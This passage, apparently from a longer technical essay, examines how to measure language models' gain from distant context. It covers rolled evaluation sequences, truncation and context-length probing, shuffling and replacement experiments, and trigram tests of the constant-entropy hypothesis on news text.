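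Rolling does allow one conclusion about misfit. Because H(i) can't rise, any rise in L must come from the misfit m, which must have grown by at least as much. On unrolled text, a rise might mean that the later text is harder. This difference is useful when testing models on inputs longer than those they saw in training, where they often deteriorate. Lin and colleagues found that the slope of the loss beyond the training length depended on the learning rate and the amount of training, and that more training often made it worse. They suggest that the models were gradually overfitting to the length of their training inputs.

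### Random windows, rolling and the join

Random windows keep the text in its natural order, but they make the positions only approximately equal in difficulty. If a document has D tokens and the window has W, the window can start anywhere from place 0 to D − W. Position i of the window can therefore hold any token from place i to place D − W + i, so the first position never holds the end of the document and the last position never holds the opening.

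This matters little when the window is short compared with the document, but with long windows it can produce a false slope. Suppose documents have 65,536 tokens, windows have 16,384, and the first 16,384 tokens of every document are 0.3 nats harder than the rest at any given context length. The harder part supplies a third of the tokens at position 0 but almost none at position 16,383. This difference alone lowers the loss curve by 0.1 nats from the first position to the last.

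Rolling avoids the problem but creates a join, the point where the end of the document meets its beginning. In D E F G H A B C, a model predicting B sees D E F G H A, and five of those six tokens originally came after B. The predicted token at position i comes from place k in the original document, where k is equally likely to be anything from 0 to T − 1. If k is smaller than i, the join is somewhere before the predicted token, which happens with probability i/T.

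The table compares the two problems for documents of 65,536 tokens. The figures are calculated from the lengths alone and don't measure how much either problem changes the loss.

| Tokens used from each sequence | Rolling: predictions at the last position that have a join before them | Random windows: places found at the first position but never at the last |
|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 1.6% | 1.6% |
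| 4,096 | 6.2% | 6.7% |
| 16,384 | 25.0% | 33.3% |
| 32,768 | 50.0% | nearly 100% |

At positions 90 and 100, which Lin and colleagues use as their example, joins affect fewer than 0.2% of predictions, so we can ignore them there. But joins affect a quarter of predictions at the end of their training length and nearly all predictions at the end of their test sequences.

The proof still holds when the text contains joins, because H(c) is the best achievable loss on rolled text, including its joins. However, the joins change what the result means. A real model might go wrong at a join in two ways, and only one of them can affect the slope.

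The model will probably predict badly for a while just after the join, because the text changes abruptly. But tokens from the first 100 places of a document make up the same fraction of the predictions, 100/T, at every position from 100 onwards. The disruption raises the loss at all of these positions by the same small amount, so it doesn't change the slope of that part of the curve.

Further past the join, the model has plenty of recent text in the right order, and the earliest part of its context is the document's ending. The share of such predictions grows with i, so they can change the curve's shape. I expect the ending to help somewhat, since it shares names and vocabulary with the opening and may reveal facts that are missing from the opening. It may also help less than an equal amount of text that came earlier in the original document. So at high positions, a rolled curve measures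 the benefit of other text from the same document, some of which a reader would not have reached yet.

An evaluator who does the rolling should store the shift s with each loss rather than discard every sequence with a join, since discarding them would leave only random windows. A token at position i after rolling was originally at k = (i + s) mod T, and a join lies before it whenever k < i. If tokens from similar original positions have similar average losses with and without a join before them, the joins are probably harmless. The evaluator can also use the stored shifts to average losses by original position and context length together, which recovers much of the information about difficulty that the rolled curve averages away.

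### How LongCrawl64 was cut

Buckman, who works at the AI developer Manifest AI, published LongCrawl64 in 2024. According to Gelada and colleagues, it consists of 6,661,465 documents from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Each document has 65,536 tokens, for a total of about 435 billion. They needed long documents because a model can't gain from distant context in short ones, and most documents in OpenWebText, a common training set, have fewer than 1,000 tokens.

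The description by the dataset's makers covers the source, the length filter and the size, but it doesn't mention rolling, so the claim that the sequences are rolled rests on Lin and colleagues. It also gives no rule for shortening documents, though the makers must have cut longer web pages to get sequences of exactly 65,536 tokens. If they kept the first 65,536 tokens of each document, the sequences have real openings but mostly lack real endings. If they split long documents into several pieces, many pieces have neither a real opening nor a real ending, and an evaluator should keep pieces of the same document together when resampling for a confidence interval.

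The proof works in both cases because it applies to whichever T tokens the dataset kept. But "every part of the document" then means every part of those T tokens, so a claim about how models predict reference lists, for instance, would need documents that still include those lists.

Anyone with the data can check whether a sequence was rolled, because the last and first tokens of a rolled sequence were originally neighbours. They can give a model the last 1,000 tokens, followed by the first 20, and measure the loss on those 20. If they are about as easy to predict as tokens in the middle of a text, the sequence is rolled. If the loss jumps as it would at the start of a new document, it probably isn't.

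### Reading a flat curve

In their main experiment, Lin and colleagues trained models of about 760 million parameters on roughly 48 billion tokens of LongCrawl64. Some were ordinary transformers, and others had a forget gate, which reduces attention to older text by an amount that depends on the text in between. The researchers compared these with three recurrent models, Mamba-2, HGRN2 and DeltaNet, and tuned the learning rate separately for each model.

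The recurrent models plateaued after 10,000 tokens, as described in the first section, while the transformers, with and without the gate, kept improving on the same sequences. This points to a weakness in the recurrent models rather than a lack of useful text. In principle, the transformers' loss could have fallen because they fit later positions better, not because they used more context, but this seems unlikely because a training input of 16,384 tokens trains a model equally at positions 10,000 and 16,000.

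Lin and colleagues also hid a sentence about San Francisco in a long irrelevant text and asked the models to recall it. In the easier version, where the hidden sentence included both the question and the answer, the transformers scored perfectly or nearly so at all lengths up to the training length. Mamba-2 and DeltaNet did poorly even within that length. This shows that some models have difficulty using distant information even when it is in the text. However, finding one out-of-place sentence is an unusual task, so the test doesn't measure how much the same weakness affects performance on ordinary text.

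Where a curve flattens depends partly on the model. Gelada and colleagues trained a small version of RWKV, another recurrent design, on full sequences of 65,536 tokens, and it gained almost nothing from context beyond 2,000 tokens. It used the context better when they replaced its memory mechanism with either ordinary attention or a new mechanism that has a larger memory.

They also tested a model with limited reach. Each of its 12 layers could look back only 32 tokens, so information could travel at most 384 tokens. On inputs of 1,024 tokens, its loss stopped falling after about position 100. If later tokens had been easier in themselves, the loss should have kept falling past position 384, where additional context could no longer reach the prediction. We would expect this flat curve from rolled text, although text with naturally uniform difficulty would produce the same result.

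A curve can also be flat because growing misfit cancels a gain from context. Suppose better use of context could lower the loss by 0.05 nats between two positions, but the model's misfit rises by the same amount. The curve is then flat even though the distant text is useful, and the model may be using some of it.

Joins could have a similar effect, but they would have to raise the loss quite a lot. Between positions 5,000 and 16,384, the share of predictions with a join before them rises from 7.6% to 25%. To hide a fall of 0.02 nats over that range, the loss on those predictions would have to be about 0.115 nats higher than on the others. The transformers' loss kept falling on text with the same joins, so joins could explain the recurrent models' plateau only if they harmed those models much more.

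## Predicting the same tokens with less context

Rolling removes the effect of token difficulty by mixing tokens from all over the document, so it can't isolate the context gain for any particular part. Truncation can isolate it because the evaluator scores the same tokens at place b twice, once with all b earlier tokens visible and once with only the last a. The rise in loss with the shorter context is the context gain ℓ(b, a) − ℓ(b, b) from the first section.

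Some published claims require this control but were made without it. In *Large language models and the entropy of English*, Scheibner, Smith and Bialek (2025) ran four open transformers on web pages from C4 and found that loss was still falling about 10,000 characters into the text. They conclude that characters that far apart depend on each other directly. But they deleted at most about 100 characters from the start of each page, so late positions always held text from late in the page. If that text is easier to predict regardless of context, some of the fall in loss doesn't come from the extra context. Without using a model, they also found weak correlations between characters thousands of places apart, though they point out that correlations can reach further than direct dependence. Scoring the same late tokens with only the last 1,000 characters visible would test their conclusion more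 directly.

### Collecting the loss at every context length

Ondřej Cífka and Antoine Liutkus use more than two context lengths in *Black-box language model explanation by context length probing*. Their method relies on a model predicting every token in its input in a single run, each from a different amount of context.

1. Choose a maximum context length. They used 1,023 tokens.
2. Run the model on the first 1,023 tokens of the document. This predicts the second token from one token of context, the third from two, and so on.
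3. Move the starting point forward by one token and run the model again. Each target that was also in the previous run now has one token less of context.
4. Continue to the end of the document, where the segments become shorter.
5. For each target, gather its losses from all these runs and sort them by context length.

One example is a passage from a Harry Potter novel that ends "mortally afraid of birds". The model predicts "birds" from one token if the context starts at "of", and from two if it starts at "afraid". Contexts that start much earlier include an owl that swoops through a window, and the loss on "birds" drops sharply once the words "owl" and "swoop" are included.

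The method needs about 10,000 runs and 9.7 million token predictions for a 10,000-token document, whereas a single pass makes only 10,000 predictions. The evaluator can't reuse computations from the previous run, because deleting the first token changes what the model computes for all the others. Cífka and Liutkus used 318 days of processor-core time, including debugging and discarded runs, on three models and 20,672 tokens of text.

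They also describe a version that starts a run only at every k-th token, which cuts the compute by a factor of k. This version still gives an average loss at every context length, but each target has a loss at only every k-th length, and its position in the document determines which ones. The averages at 50 and 51 tokens of context therefore cover different targets, which the control was meant to prevent. Lengths that differ by a multiple of k share their targets, except for a few near the start of the document, so an evaluator using this version should compare only those lengths.

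Most claims can be tested with just two context lengths. If the model accepts inputs long enough for the 10,000-token document, one pass gives the loss on each token with all earlier tokens visible. For the short context, a 640-token window slides forward 128 tokens at a time, and only the last 128 tokens in each window are scored, so each has between 512 and 639 tokens of context. The two runs together make about 58,000 predictions, less than 1% of the number required for full probing.

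### What GPT-2 and GPT-J gained

Cífka and Liutkus applied the full method to two versions of GPT-2, with 117 million and 1.5 billion parameters, and to GPT-J, with 6.1 billion. They tested the models on eight English documents, including fiction, a software manual and proceedings of the European Parliament. Most of the gains came from relatively short contexts, between 8 and 256 tokens.

For most parts of speech, GPT-J's loss levelled off at around 16 to 64 tokens of context. Proper nouns were the hardest category to predict with little context, but their loss fell steadily as the context grew. At 162 tokens they became easier to predict than common nouns, and their loss kept falling after that. This fits the "Dursley" example in the first section.

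The flat end of these curves probably understates the gain from long contexts. A target with fewer than c predecessors can't have c tokens of context, so Cífka and Liutkus use its loss with all its predecessors visible. With eight documents and a maximum context of 1,023 tokens, this could affect up to 40% of the targets. Those targets add nothing to the gain at the longest contexts but still count in the average. Keeping only targets with at least 1,023 predecessors would fix this.

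### How the cut can raise the loss

An input that starts in the middle of a document may be unfamiliar to the model, and this alone can raise the loss. A beginning-of-text marker before the fragment can make this worse, because in training the marker came before the actual beginnings of documents. The problem should be greatest when a is small, because the targets are then close to the cut.

Cífka and Liutkus argue that truncation is legitimate for large language models because developers usually train them on chunks of 1,024 or 2,048 tokens that can start anywhere in a document. For models with a different kind of training data, they suggest retraining or fine-tuning with randomly shifted starting points.

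*Sharp Nearby, Fuzzy Far Away* (Khandelwal et al., 2018) gives some idea of how large the problem can be. It examines an LSTM, a type of recurrent network that was standard before transformers. The model had trained with long histories, and cutting its context to 13 words at test time raised its perplexity by 25%, or about 0.22 nats. The paper compares this with an earlier LSTM trained for a 13-word context, where the increase was only about 8%, or 0.08 nats. The models' training also differed in other ways, so the comparison is rough. But if training on short contexts explains the whole difference, about 0.15 of the 0.22 nats came from the mismatch between training and test contexts, and only the rest came from losing useful text. The paper therefore describes its losses on altered contexts as upper bounds.

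An evaluator can check for part of this effect by moving each cut back to the nearest sentence boundary, which adds only a few tokens of distant text. If the loss on the targets falls noticeably, starting the context mid-sentence was probably raising it.

Truncation also moves the target to an earlier position in the input, which can change the loss by itself because some models handle certain positions better than others. *Short-Context Dominance* (Vakilian, Wang and colleagues, 2025) keeps the positions fixed by feeding in the full text and blocking the model's attention to the early part. The block has to apply to every visible token as well as to the final prediction, because otherwise the visible tokens can carry information forward from the hidden ones. In a model that represents position only through the distances between tokens, blocking and deleting should give the same loss, because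 deletion doesn't change the distances among the remaining tokens.

### Deleting, shuffling and replacing distant text

Evaluators can also keep the input at its full length but shuffle the distant tokens or replace them with equally long text from another document.

| Change to the distant text | Input length and positions | What the model can still use | What else may raise the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
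| Delete it | Shorter input, earlier positions | Nothing | An unfamiliar start |
| Shuffle its tokens | Unchanged | Which words occurred and how often | Scrambled text |
| Replace it with text from a random document | Unchanged | Nothing about this document | Misleading names and topics |

Replacing the earlier context with text from another document keeps the length and positions unchanged, so any change in loss can't come from moving the target to an unfamiliar position. But it still creates an abrupt change of subject where the two texts meet. If both texts are novels, the model may also keep assigning probability to the first novel's character names after the second begins. Shuffling the earlier words keeps the vocabulary but destroys the order, so comparing shuffling with replacement shows how much the words help apart from their order.

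Running all three on the same targets lets the evaluator divide up the loss:

ℓ(deleted) − ℓ(full) = [ℓ(deleted) − ℓ(replaced)] + [ℓ(replaced) − ℓ(shuffled)] + [ℓ(shuffled) − ℓ(full)]

Suppose the loss is 2.70 nats with the full text, 2.73 with the distant part shuffled, 2.80 with it replaced by unrelated text, and 2.78 with it deleted. Losing the word order raised the loss by 0.03 nats, and losing the words raised it by another 0.07. Replacement raised the loss by 0.02 nats more than deletion did, so at least that much of its effect came from the model's poor handling of the unrelated text.

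An unrelated document chosen at random gives an ideal predictor no information about the target, so the ideal loss is h(b, a) under both deletion and replacement. By definition, misfit can't be negative, so both measured losses are at or above h(b, a), and the lower one is closer to it. An evaluator who runs both should therefore prefer the smaller estimate of the context gain, but only when comparing average losses. Choosing the lower loss separately for each token would use knowledge of the target token and bias the result downwards.

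A rise in loss after shuffling also doesn't prove that the model was using the order. In *What Context Features Can Transformer Language Models Use?*, O'Connor and Andreas (2021) point out that a model might be unable to use distant text and still do worse when someone changes that text's structure at test time. To avoid this problem, they trained models on the altered contexts and measured how much of the benefit of additional context survived. Shuffling the words within each sentence, or deleting everything except nouns, removed less than 15% of that benefit.

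If shuffling doesn't raise the loss, the result is easier to interpret. *Multi-scale Transformer Language Models* (2020) reports an experiment in which a model trained on ordinary text predicted the last 256 tokens of 512-token sequences after the first 256 had been shuffled. Shuffling barely changed the likelihood of tokens more than 50 tokens past the shuffled part. The model evidently made little use of word order more than 50 tokens back, though it may still have used the words themselves.

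Context length itself can also hurt performance. *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (2025) replaced the irrelevant text in prompts with blank space. With 30,000 blank tokens, the scores of two open models of 7 and 8 billion parameters fell by at least 7% on every task, and in one case by 48%. Three commercial models were less affected. These are scores on tasks such as arithmetic problems, and the effect on next-token loss could be much smaller. But if length also increases next-token loss, truncation removes that harm along with the useful text, and the measured context gain is the benefit of the text minus the harm from length.

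*Distractor-Aware Truncation* (2026) separates those two effects on long-context benchmarks. Ordinary truncation removes both relevant and distracting passages, so the paper compares it with a version that removes only distractors. Across four recent commercial models, the two versions led to different and sometimes opposite conclusions about whether less context helps. Nobody has labelled the distractors in ordinary text, so an evaluator measuring loss usually can't separate the two effects.

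### About 200 tokens for an LSTM

Khandelwal and colleagues used all three interventions on news articles from the Penn Treebank and on Wikipedia articles from WikiText-2. They trained three copies of their LSTM on each collection, using 0.9 million tokens from the Penn Treebank and 2.1 million from WikiText-2, and averaged the results.

For truncation, they varied the visible context from 5 to 1,000 tokens and looked for the point where perplexity came within about 1% of its value with unlimited context. This was 150 tokens for the news articles and 250 for Wikipedia, which they summarized as about 200. Changing the model's size and training settings changed its perplexity but not this pattern. A 1% difference in perplexity is only about 0.01 nats of loss, so text beyond 200 tokens added very little on average, though it still helped the model predict infrequent words. Frequent words gained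 almost nothing from context beyond 50 tokens.

For the other two interventions, they gave the model 300 tokens of context. Shuffling words within a 20-token stretch made a large difference only when the stretch was right next to the target. Shuffling everything more than 50 tokens away had no effect on the loss, but replacing it with random text from the training set raised the loss. So at that distance the LSTM was still using the words but not their order. They describe what the model retains from that distance as a rough representation of the topic.

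### Little average gain beyond 2,000 tokens in 2021

Sun, Krishna and colleagues (2021), in *Do Long-Range Language Models Actually Use Long-Range Context?*, asked the same question about transformers that accept about 8,000 tokens. They mainly studied the Routing Transformer, which has 490 million parameters. In its top two layers, some of the attention reaches distant tokens by grouping tokens with similar content, while the other layers attend only to nearby text. For comparison, they made a Local Transformer by replacing the grouped attention with local attention, which limited the model's reach to about 5,000 tokens.

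They tested both models on 49 books from PG-19, a collection of books published before 1919. Each run scored only 10 tokens near the end of the input, so all the scored tokens had roughly the same amount of context. Scoring the full validation set this way would have taken about 104 hours on one graphics processor for the longest inputs alone, so they sampled 220,000 tokens in proportion to each book's length.

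Perplexity stopped improving after about 2,000 tokens of context for the Routing Transformer and about 1,000 for the Local Transformer. The gap between the two models was about the same at all context lengths, which suggests that the Routing Transformer was better mainly because it predicted more accurately from nearby text. Shuffling or replacing up to 6,000 distant tokens had almost no effect on overall perplexity as long as the most recent 2,000 stayed intact. Replacing the distant tokens gave consistently slightly higher perplexity than shuffling them, and shuffling them gave slightly lower perplexity than leaving them unchanged.

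They also found that the Routing Transformer's loss on about the last 20 tokens of an input rose as the input grew longer. Scoring those tokens would have hidden some of the benefit of longer contexts, so they scored tokens 40 to 50 places from the end instead. When testing an unfamiliar model, it helps to compare a few target locations near the end of the input before choosing one.

The flat average hid some use of distant text. About 22,000 of the targets had last appeared more than 2,000 tokens earlier, and the Routing Transformer kept improving on these as its context grew to 8,000 tokens. In one novel it had to predict the "V" of "Chapter V", and the heading "Chapter IV" was 2,300 tokens back. When Sun and colleagues changed the old heading to "Chapter V", the loss on the new "V" rose by more than 10 nats, so the model was clearly using the old heading. The size of the rise is harder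 to interpret, because the altered heading made "VI" the natural continuation. Deleting the heading would probably have raised the loss less.

### Gains up to 64,000 tokens in 2024

Later models gained from much more distant text. *What Kinds of Tokens Benefit from Distant Text?* (Hu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) tested three models with 6 or 7 billion parameters and context windows of at least 100,000 tokens. The researchers used six books from the PG-19 test set, all longer than 64,000 tokens, and repeatedly doubled the visible context from 2,000 tokens to 64,000. They scored between 10 and 400 tokens per window, which kept the context within about 0.6% of its intended length except near the start of each book.

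| Visible context | Yi-6B-200K | YaRN-7B-128K | LongLoRA-7B-100K |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 2.105 | 1.944 | 2.084 |
| 8,000 | 2.055 | 1.896 | 2.022 |
| 32,000 | 2.024 | 1.867 | 1.985 |
| 64,000 | 2.015 | 1.859 | 1.976 |

Hu and colleagues label these figures perplexity, but their formula averages the negative logarithms without taking the exponential, so they are losses in nats. Lengthening the context from 2,000 to 32,000 tokens lowered the loss by 0.08 to 0.10 nats. Each doubling helped less than the previous one. Going from 2,000 to 4,000 tokens lowered the loss by about 0.03 nats, and going from 32,000 to 64,000 lowered it by about 0.009.

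Six books is a small sample, but the loss fell at every doubling for all three models. The averages probably understate the gain for tokens late in a book, because the formula also includes earlier tokens whose input doesn't change. For example, a token 10,000 places into a book has the same input with 32,000 tokens of context as with 64,000.

A gain of 0.08 nats in the Routing Transformer would have lowered its perplexity from about 35 to about 32, which Sun and colleagues could hardly have missed. Both groups used books from the same collection, so the text evidently contained useful information that the earlier model failed to use. Part of the difference may also come from memorization, because old public-domain books are easy to find online and a newer model may have been trained on some of these books. More context could then help it recall the book as well as learn from the text.

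Hu and colleagues raise a different doubt. As the context grew, the models became more confident even in predictions that turned out wrong, and they suggest that this overconfidence may help explain the falling loss. I don't find this persuasive as it stands. When an overconfident model becomes more confident still, its average loss usually rises, because its wrong predictions add more loss than its correct ones remove. Extra confidence by itself would lower the loss only if the models had been underconfident with short contexts, which would be misfit in ℓ(b, a). Comparing the models' actual loss at 2,000 tokens with the loss implied by their own probabilities would help settle this, since an underconfident model's actual loss is lower than its implied loss.

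### Why small averages don't rule out real use

Vakilian and colleagues measured how often a model needs distant text. They defined the minimal context length of a prediction as the smallest number of recent tokens the model needs to rank the correct next token first, with a probability at least 0.2 higher than the runner-up's. They included only tokens that the model predicts correctly and confidently with the full text.

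They tested three models of 7 or 8 billion parameters on six collections of text. They used the first 1,000 tokens of each document for news, Wikipedia and short stories, and inputs of 6,000 to 7,000 tokens for government reports, meeting transcripts and book chapters. They started with 32 tokens of context and lengthened it in steps of 16 or 64. In about 75 to 80% of cases, the last 32 to 96 tokens were enough.

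This result measures only whether the model's top prediction is correct, which can happen long before the loss stops falling. If 32 tokens of context give the correct token a probability of 0.6 and the full text raises it to 0.9, the minimal context length is 32, but the rest of the text still lowers the loss by 0.41 nats. The selection also leaves out tokens that the model never ranks first. Raising the probability of a rare name from 0.01 to 0.10 lowers its loss by 2.3 nats, yet that token has no minimal context length.

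Vakilian and colleagues therefore repeated the test with the stricter requirement that the whole probability distribution be close to the one the model gives with the full text. The table compares the results for LLaMA-3-8B.

| Text | Recent tokens allowed | Correct, confident top prediction | Similar whole distribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government reports | 96 | 75.2% | 36.4% |
| News | 64 | 80.5% | 45.4% |
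| Wikipedia | 64 | 78.2% | 31.7% |

So distant text noticeably changed the distribution in more than half the cases, though it was rarely needed for the top prediction. Some of those changes may have made the predictions worse. Comparing distributions shows how much the model's output depends on distant text, but only the loss shows whether that dependence helps.

The average gain from more context can be small because few tokens benefit, because lower loss on some tokens is cancelled by higher loss on others, or both. If distant text lowers the loss by 3 nats on 1% of tokens and doesn't affect the others, the mean falls by 0.03 nats. If it lowers the loss by 10 nats on a chapter number that appears once every 5,000 tokens, the mean falls by 0.002 nats, far too little to see on a plot. Cancellation was common in the books that Hu and colleagues used, where doubling the context from 2,000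 to 4,000 tokens lowered Yi's loss on 52.6% of tokens and raised it on 43.7%. For this reason, some researchers restrict their metrics to tokens that depend on distant context.

Small gains per token also add up over a long text. Extending Yi's context from 2,000 to 32,000 tokens gives an average gain of 0.081 nats per token, or 81 nats over a 1,000-token passage. The model would therefore give the whole passage about 10³⁵ times as much probability with the longer context as with the shorter one.

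## Testing whether later tokens are easier in themselves

Truncation measures the context gain on a fixed set of tokens. To estimate token difficulty, an evaluator can score every position with a short-context predictor such as a trigram model, which uses only the previous two tokens whether it is at position 50 or position 500. If a transformer's loss falls because later tokens are easier in themselves, the short-context predictor's loss should fall too.

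Suppose the predictor sees c tokens, and let S(i) be its mean loss at position i in sequences that begin where documents begin. Then

S(a) − S(b) = [h(a, c) − h(b, c)] + [m(a, c) − m(b, c)]

where h is again the ideal loss and m is the short-context predictor's own misfit. The bracket with h is the difference in token difficulty at c tokens of context.

Truncating the transformer's own input to two tokens would estimate the same thing, but such short inputs are unusual for a transformer, whereas a trigram model always predicts from two tokens. However, the split requires token difficulty at *a* tokens of context (50 in the invented example), and a trigram model measures it at two. Late text could be harder than early text to predict from two tokens but no harder from fifty. Repeating the test with predictors that see 8 and 32 tokens would show whether the difference shrinks as context grows.

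### The constancy hypothesis

In information theory, the most efficient way to send information through a noisy channel is at a constant rate. Genzel and Charniak reasoned that if writers communicate efficiently, each word should carry the same amount of information on average for a reader who has read everything before it. In 2002 no model used distant text well enough to test this directly, so they tested a consequence of it.

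Let X be the next word, L its local context and C its distant context. Genzel and Charniak define L as the earlier words of the same sentence and C as all the previous sentences. Then

H(X | C, L) = H(X | L) − I(X; C | L)

Here H(X | L) is the uncertainty about X that remains for an ideal reader who knows only L. The last term, the conditional mutual information, is the average amount by which also knowing C reduces that uncertainty. It is the context gain of an ideal predictor. (Verma and colleagues print this term as I(X; C, L), which would subtract the information in L a second time.)

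The distant context grows with every sentence, so we would expect the last term to grow too. If the left side stays constant, H(X | L) has to rise by the same amount. Suppose the uncertainty with full context is 3.0 nats in both sentence 2 and sentence 20, and the distant context reduces it by 0.2 nats in sentence 2 and 0.5 in sentence 20. The uncertainty with local context alone must then be 3.2 nats in sentence 2 and 3.5 in sentence 20.

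Genzel and Charniak trained an n-gram model on *Wall Street Journal* articles from the Penn Treebank and averaged its loss per word by sentence number. They call the model a trigram, but their formula uses the previous three words of the sentence. The loss rose with sentence number, most clearly over the early sentences. A model based on a grammatical parser had a lower loss but showed the same rise.

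They also tried a method that needs no trained model. For each sentence, they counted how many of its opening words occurred in the same order in 3 million words of other *Wall Street Journal* text. A longer match means a more predictable opening. Predictability again declined through the articles, except for a strong anomaly at the second sentence. In that collection, 1.5% of second sentences began with "the terms were not disclosed".

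Later sentences could be harder because they contain rarer words or because they use common words less predictably. Genzel and Charniak found signs of both. The loss rose even for determiners and prepositions, which come from small sets of words that hardly change over a document. They then mixed the n-gram probabilities with word frequencies from earlier sentences, giving the frequencies a 10% weight. This lowered the loss clearly for nouns and slightly for verbs, but not for determiners or prepositions. So a local predictor does worse on late nouns partly because it has no record of the words already used.

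Keller's *The Entropy Rate Principle as a Predictor of Processing Effort* repeated the n-gram test on the same articles and found a weaker effect. Over the first 25 sentences, the correlation between sentence number and trigram loss was 0.64 for averages at each sentence number but only 0.06 for individual sentences. Averaging removes the variation between sentences at the same position, so the low figure doesn't contradict the average trend, but it means that a sentence's position is a very weak predictor of how hard that sentence is.

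Sentence length is a more serious problem, because later sentences in these articles tend to be shorter. In a shorter sentence, a larger share of the words comes near the beginning, where there is little local context, which raises the average loss per word. After Keller controlled for length, the correlation for individual sentences was still positive, at about 0.08, so shorter sentences don't fully explain the rise.

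Keller also describes a follow-up, *Variation of Entropy and Parse Trees of Sentences* (Genzel and Charniak, 2003), which extended the test beyond these articles. It found the rise within paragraphs, in Russian and Spanish, and in several genres, though the size of the rise varied between genres.

None of this establishes the constancy hypothesis because, as Verma and colleagues point out, a rise in H(X | L) is necessary for constancy but not sufficient. If the local uncertainty in the example rose only to 3.3 nats, the uncertainty with full context would fall from 3.0 to 2.8.

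*Constant conditional entropy and related hypotheses* (Ferrer-i-Cancho, Dębowski and Moscoso del Prado Martín, 2013) argues that constancy is wrong because it conflicts with Hilberg's law. Under this law, which is based on Shannon's guessing data, uncertainty about the next character falls roughly in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of characters before it, up to about 100. The two conflict if the law holds for text read from its first character. If the law instead describes passages taken from anywhere in a text, it gives only the context gain, and later text could still become harder by enough to offset that gain. Settling this requires a model that can use the whole document.

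### News articles under a trigram model and GPT-2

Verma and colleagues ran a trigram model and GPT-2 on the same news articles. They used three large collections: *New York Times* articles from 1987 to 2007, Common Crawl News and the Arabic collection Al-Ittihad. From Common Crawl News, they kept only articles written after 2018, so GPT-2 could not have seen them in training. They sampled 100,000 articles for training and 10,000 for testing from each English collection. They also repeated the original test on the Penn Treebank.

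Their trigram model gives a weight of 0.5 to how often a word followed the previous two words in the training articles, 0.3 to how often it followed the previous word, and 0.2 to its overall frequency. They fine-tuned GPT-2 on each large collection by training it further on articles of the same kind. For Arabic they used AraGPT-2, which has the same design. They added up GPT-2's losses on the tokens of each word to get a loss per word, then averaged these losses at each position. They stopped at position 500 because longer articles were scarce.

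| Collection | Test articles | Trigram loss | Loss of the 1.5-billion-parameter model after a sharp early fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| *New York Times* | 10,000 | Rises | Keeps falling, more and more slowly |
| Common Crawl News | 10,000 | Rises | Rises sharply, then stays roughly constant |
| Al-Ittihad (Arabic) | 2,000 | Rises | Rises slowly, then begins to fall |
| Penn Treebank | 400 | Rises | Levels off |

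The trigram results replicate Genzel and Charniak on much more text, and differences in sentence length can't have produced them because Verma and colleagues averaged by word position. If we take the trigram curves at face value, later words in news articles are harder to predict from the previous two words. The difficulty bracket at two tokens of context is then negative, so the early fall in GPT-2's loss can't be explained by later text being easier.

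Writers' habits could produce this pattern. A news article may introduce someone with a full title and name, in which each word helps to predict the next, and later use only the surname. The surname alone is harder to guess from two words of context, but easy for someone who has read the article from the start.

GPT-2's curves don't clearly support constancy or show a steady decline. After the first part of the article, the growing benefit of context only sometimes outweighs the growing local difficulty. Verma and colleagues found the same overall decline on the *New York Times* with all four sizes of GPT-2, from 124 million to 1.5 billion parameters. On 1,000 of those articles, the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 had a lower loss and a similar trend.

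Verma and colleagues attribute the early rise in the Common Crawl News loss curve to the articles' titles, which made the opening words unusually easy to predict. They gave the models each article's title as context but plotted only the losses on the body, so even the first plotted word had informative text before it. On Common Crawl News, they compared this with a model trained and tested without titles. The title lowered the loss on the opening words considerably but made only a marginal difference after 100 words.

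Fine-tuning also lowered the loss most at the start of articles. Verma and colleagues suggest that a model without fine-tuning has to infer the kind of document from the text, while fine-tuning provides that information in advance. On Al-Ittihad this reversed the overall trend. A Mann-Kendall test, which checks whether values tend to rise or fall along a series, found a falling trend before fine-tuning and a rising one after it, both with p-values below one in a million. The articles were the same, so the ideal loss was too, and the reversal came entirely from misfit. Recognizing the kind of document is a use of earlier text, but the gain from it is little guide to how much earlier text would help a model already fitted to the genre. Verma and colleagues leave the Mann-Kendall test out of their main argument because its result depends heavily on where the series ends.

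They tried longer documents once, using GPT-2 to score up to 5,000 words of Wikipedia articles. GPT-2 accepts only 1,024 tokens, so they used a sliding window that moved 64 tokens at a time. Beyond the first window, every token had between 960 and 1,023 tokens of context, so GPT-2 was itself a limited-context predictor for the rest of the article. They expected its loss to rise there, for the same reason that a trigram's loss does. The loss went up and down without a clear trend. Few articles were that long, so the averages were too noisy to show whether difficulty was changing.

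### Where the trigram evidence is weak

A trigram model's misfit can vary with position and create a false rise in loss. Verma and colleagues replaced every word that occurred fewer than five times in the training articles with a single "unknown" symbol, which is much easier to predict than the actual word. Rare words are also more common at the start of documents. Verma and colleagues used this to explain why the trigram model sometimes did better than GPT-2 on opening words.

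The replacement could even reverse the slope. In a hypothetical text, common words have a loss of 5 nats at every position, rare words have a loss of 10 nats, and rare words make up 10% of the text at the start and 5% later. The mean loss then falls from 5.50 to 5.25 nats. If the unknown symbol replaces the rare words and has a loss of 2.5 nats, the mean rises from 4.75 to 4.88 nats, so the trigram curve makes the later text look harder even though it is easier.

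This probably doesn't explain the whole rise, since Genzel and Charniak also found a rise for determiners and prepositions, which are too common to be replaced this way. But it means the size of the rise in Verma and colleagues' curves isn't a reliable estimate of token difficulty.

Genzel and Charniak also didn't keep the set of articles fixed. They note that most of their articles were short, so part of the rise could come from short articles dropping out of the average.

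A formulaic opening can lower the early loss, as a stock phrase like the one about undisclosed terms does, or raise it, as a byline with an unfamiliar name does. In a second test on British newspapers, Keller excluded the first two "sentences" of each article because they held the title and the author's name. An evaluator can plot the short-context curve with and without the opening to see whether a trend continues through the body of the document or comes from the first few lines.

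Most of this evidence also comes from news, which has its own conventions for what goes first. Verma and colleagues don't expect their trends to hold in every other domain, and give spoken dialogue as an example. For longer documents, the best evidence is still from Lufkin and colleagues, who found nearly equal difficulty at three points in books and scientific documents but didn't include the openings. The openings of web pages and computer code, both common in training data, need separate tests.

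A small neural model that uses the transformer's tokenizer avoids the unknown symbol and lets the evaluator score exactly the same tokens. The evaluator should cut the model's input to the last c tokens rather than limit how far back each layer reaches, because that reach adds up over layers.

### A transformer that sees one token

A transformer without attention predicts each token only from the one before it. Tandon, Dalal and colleagues (2025) built such a model as a toy example in *End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context*, before turning to models of up to 3 billion parameters. The toy model had two blocks and was trained on 128-token inputs from a filtered collection of web pages. For comparison, they also trained a version with attention layers.

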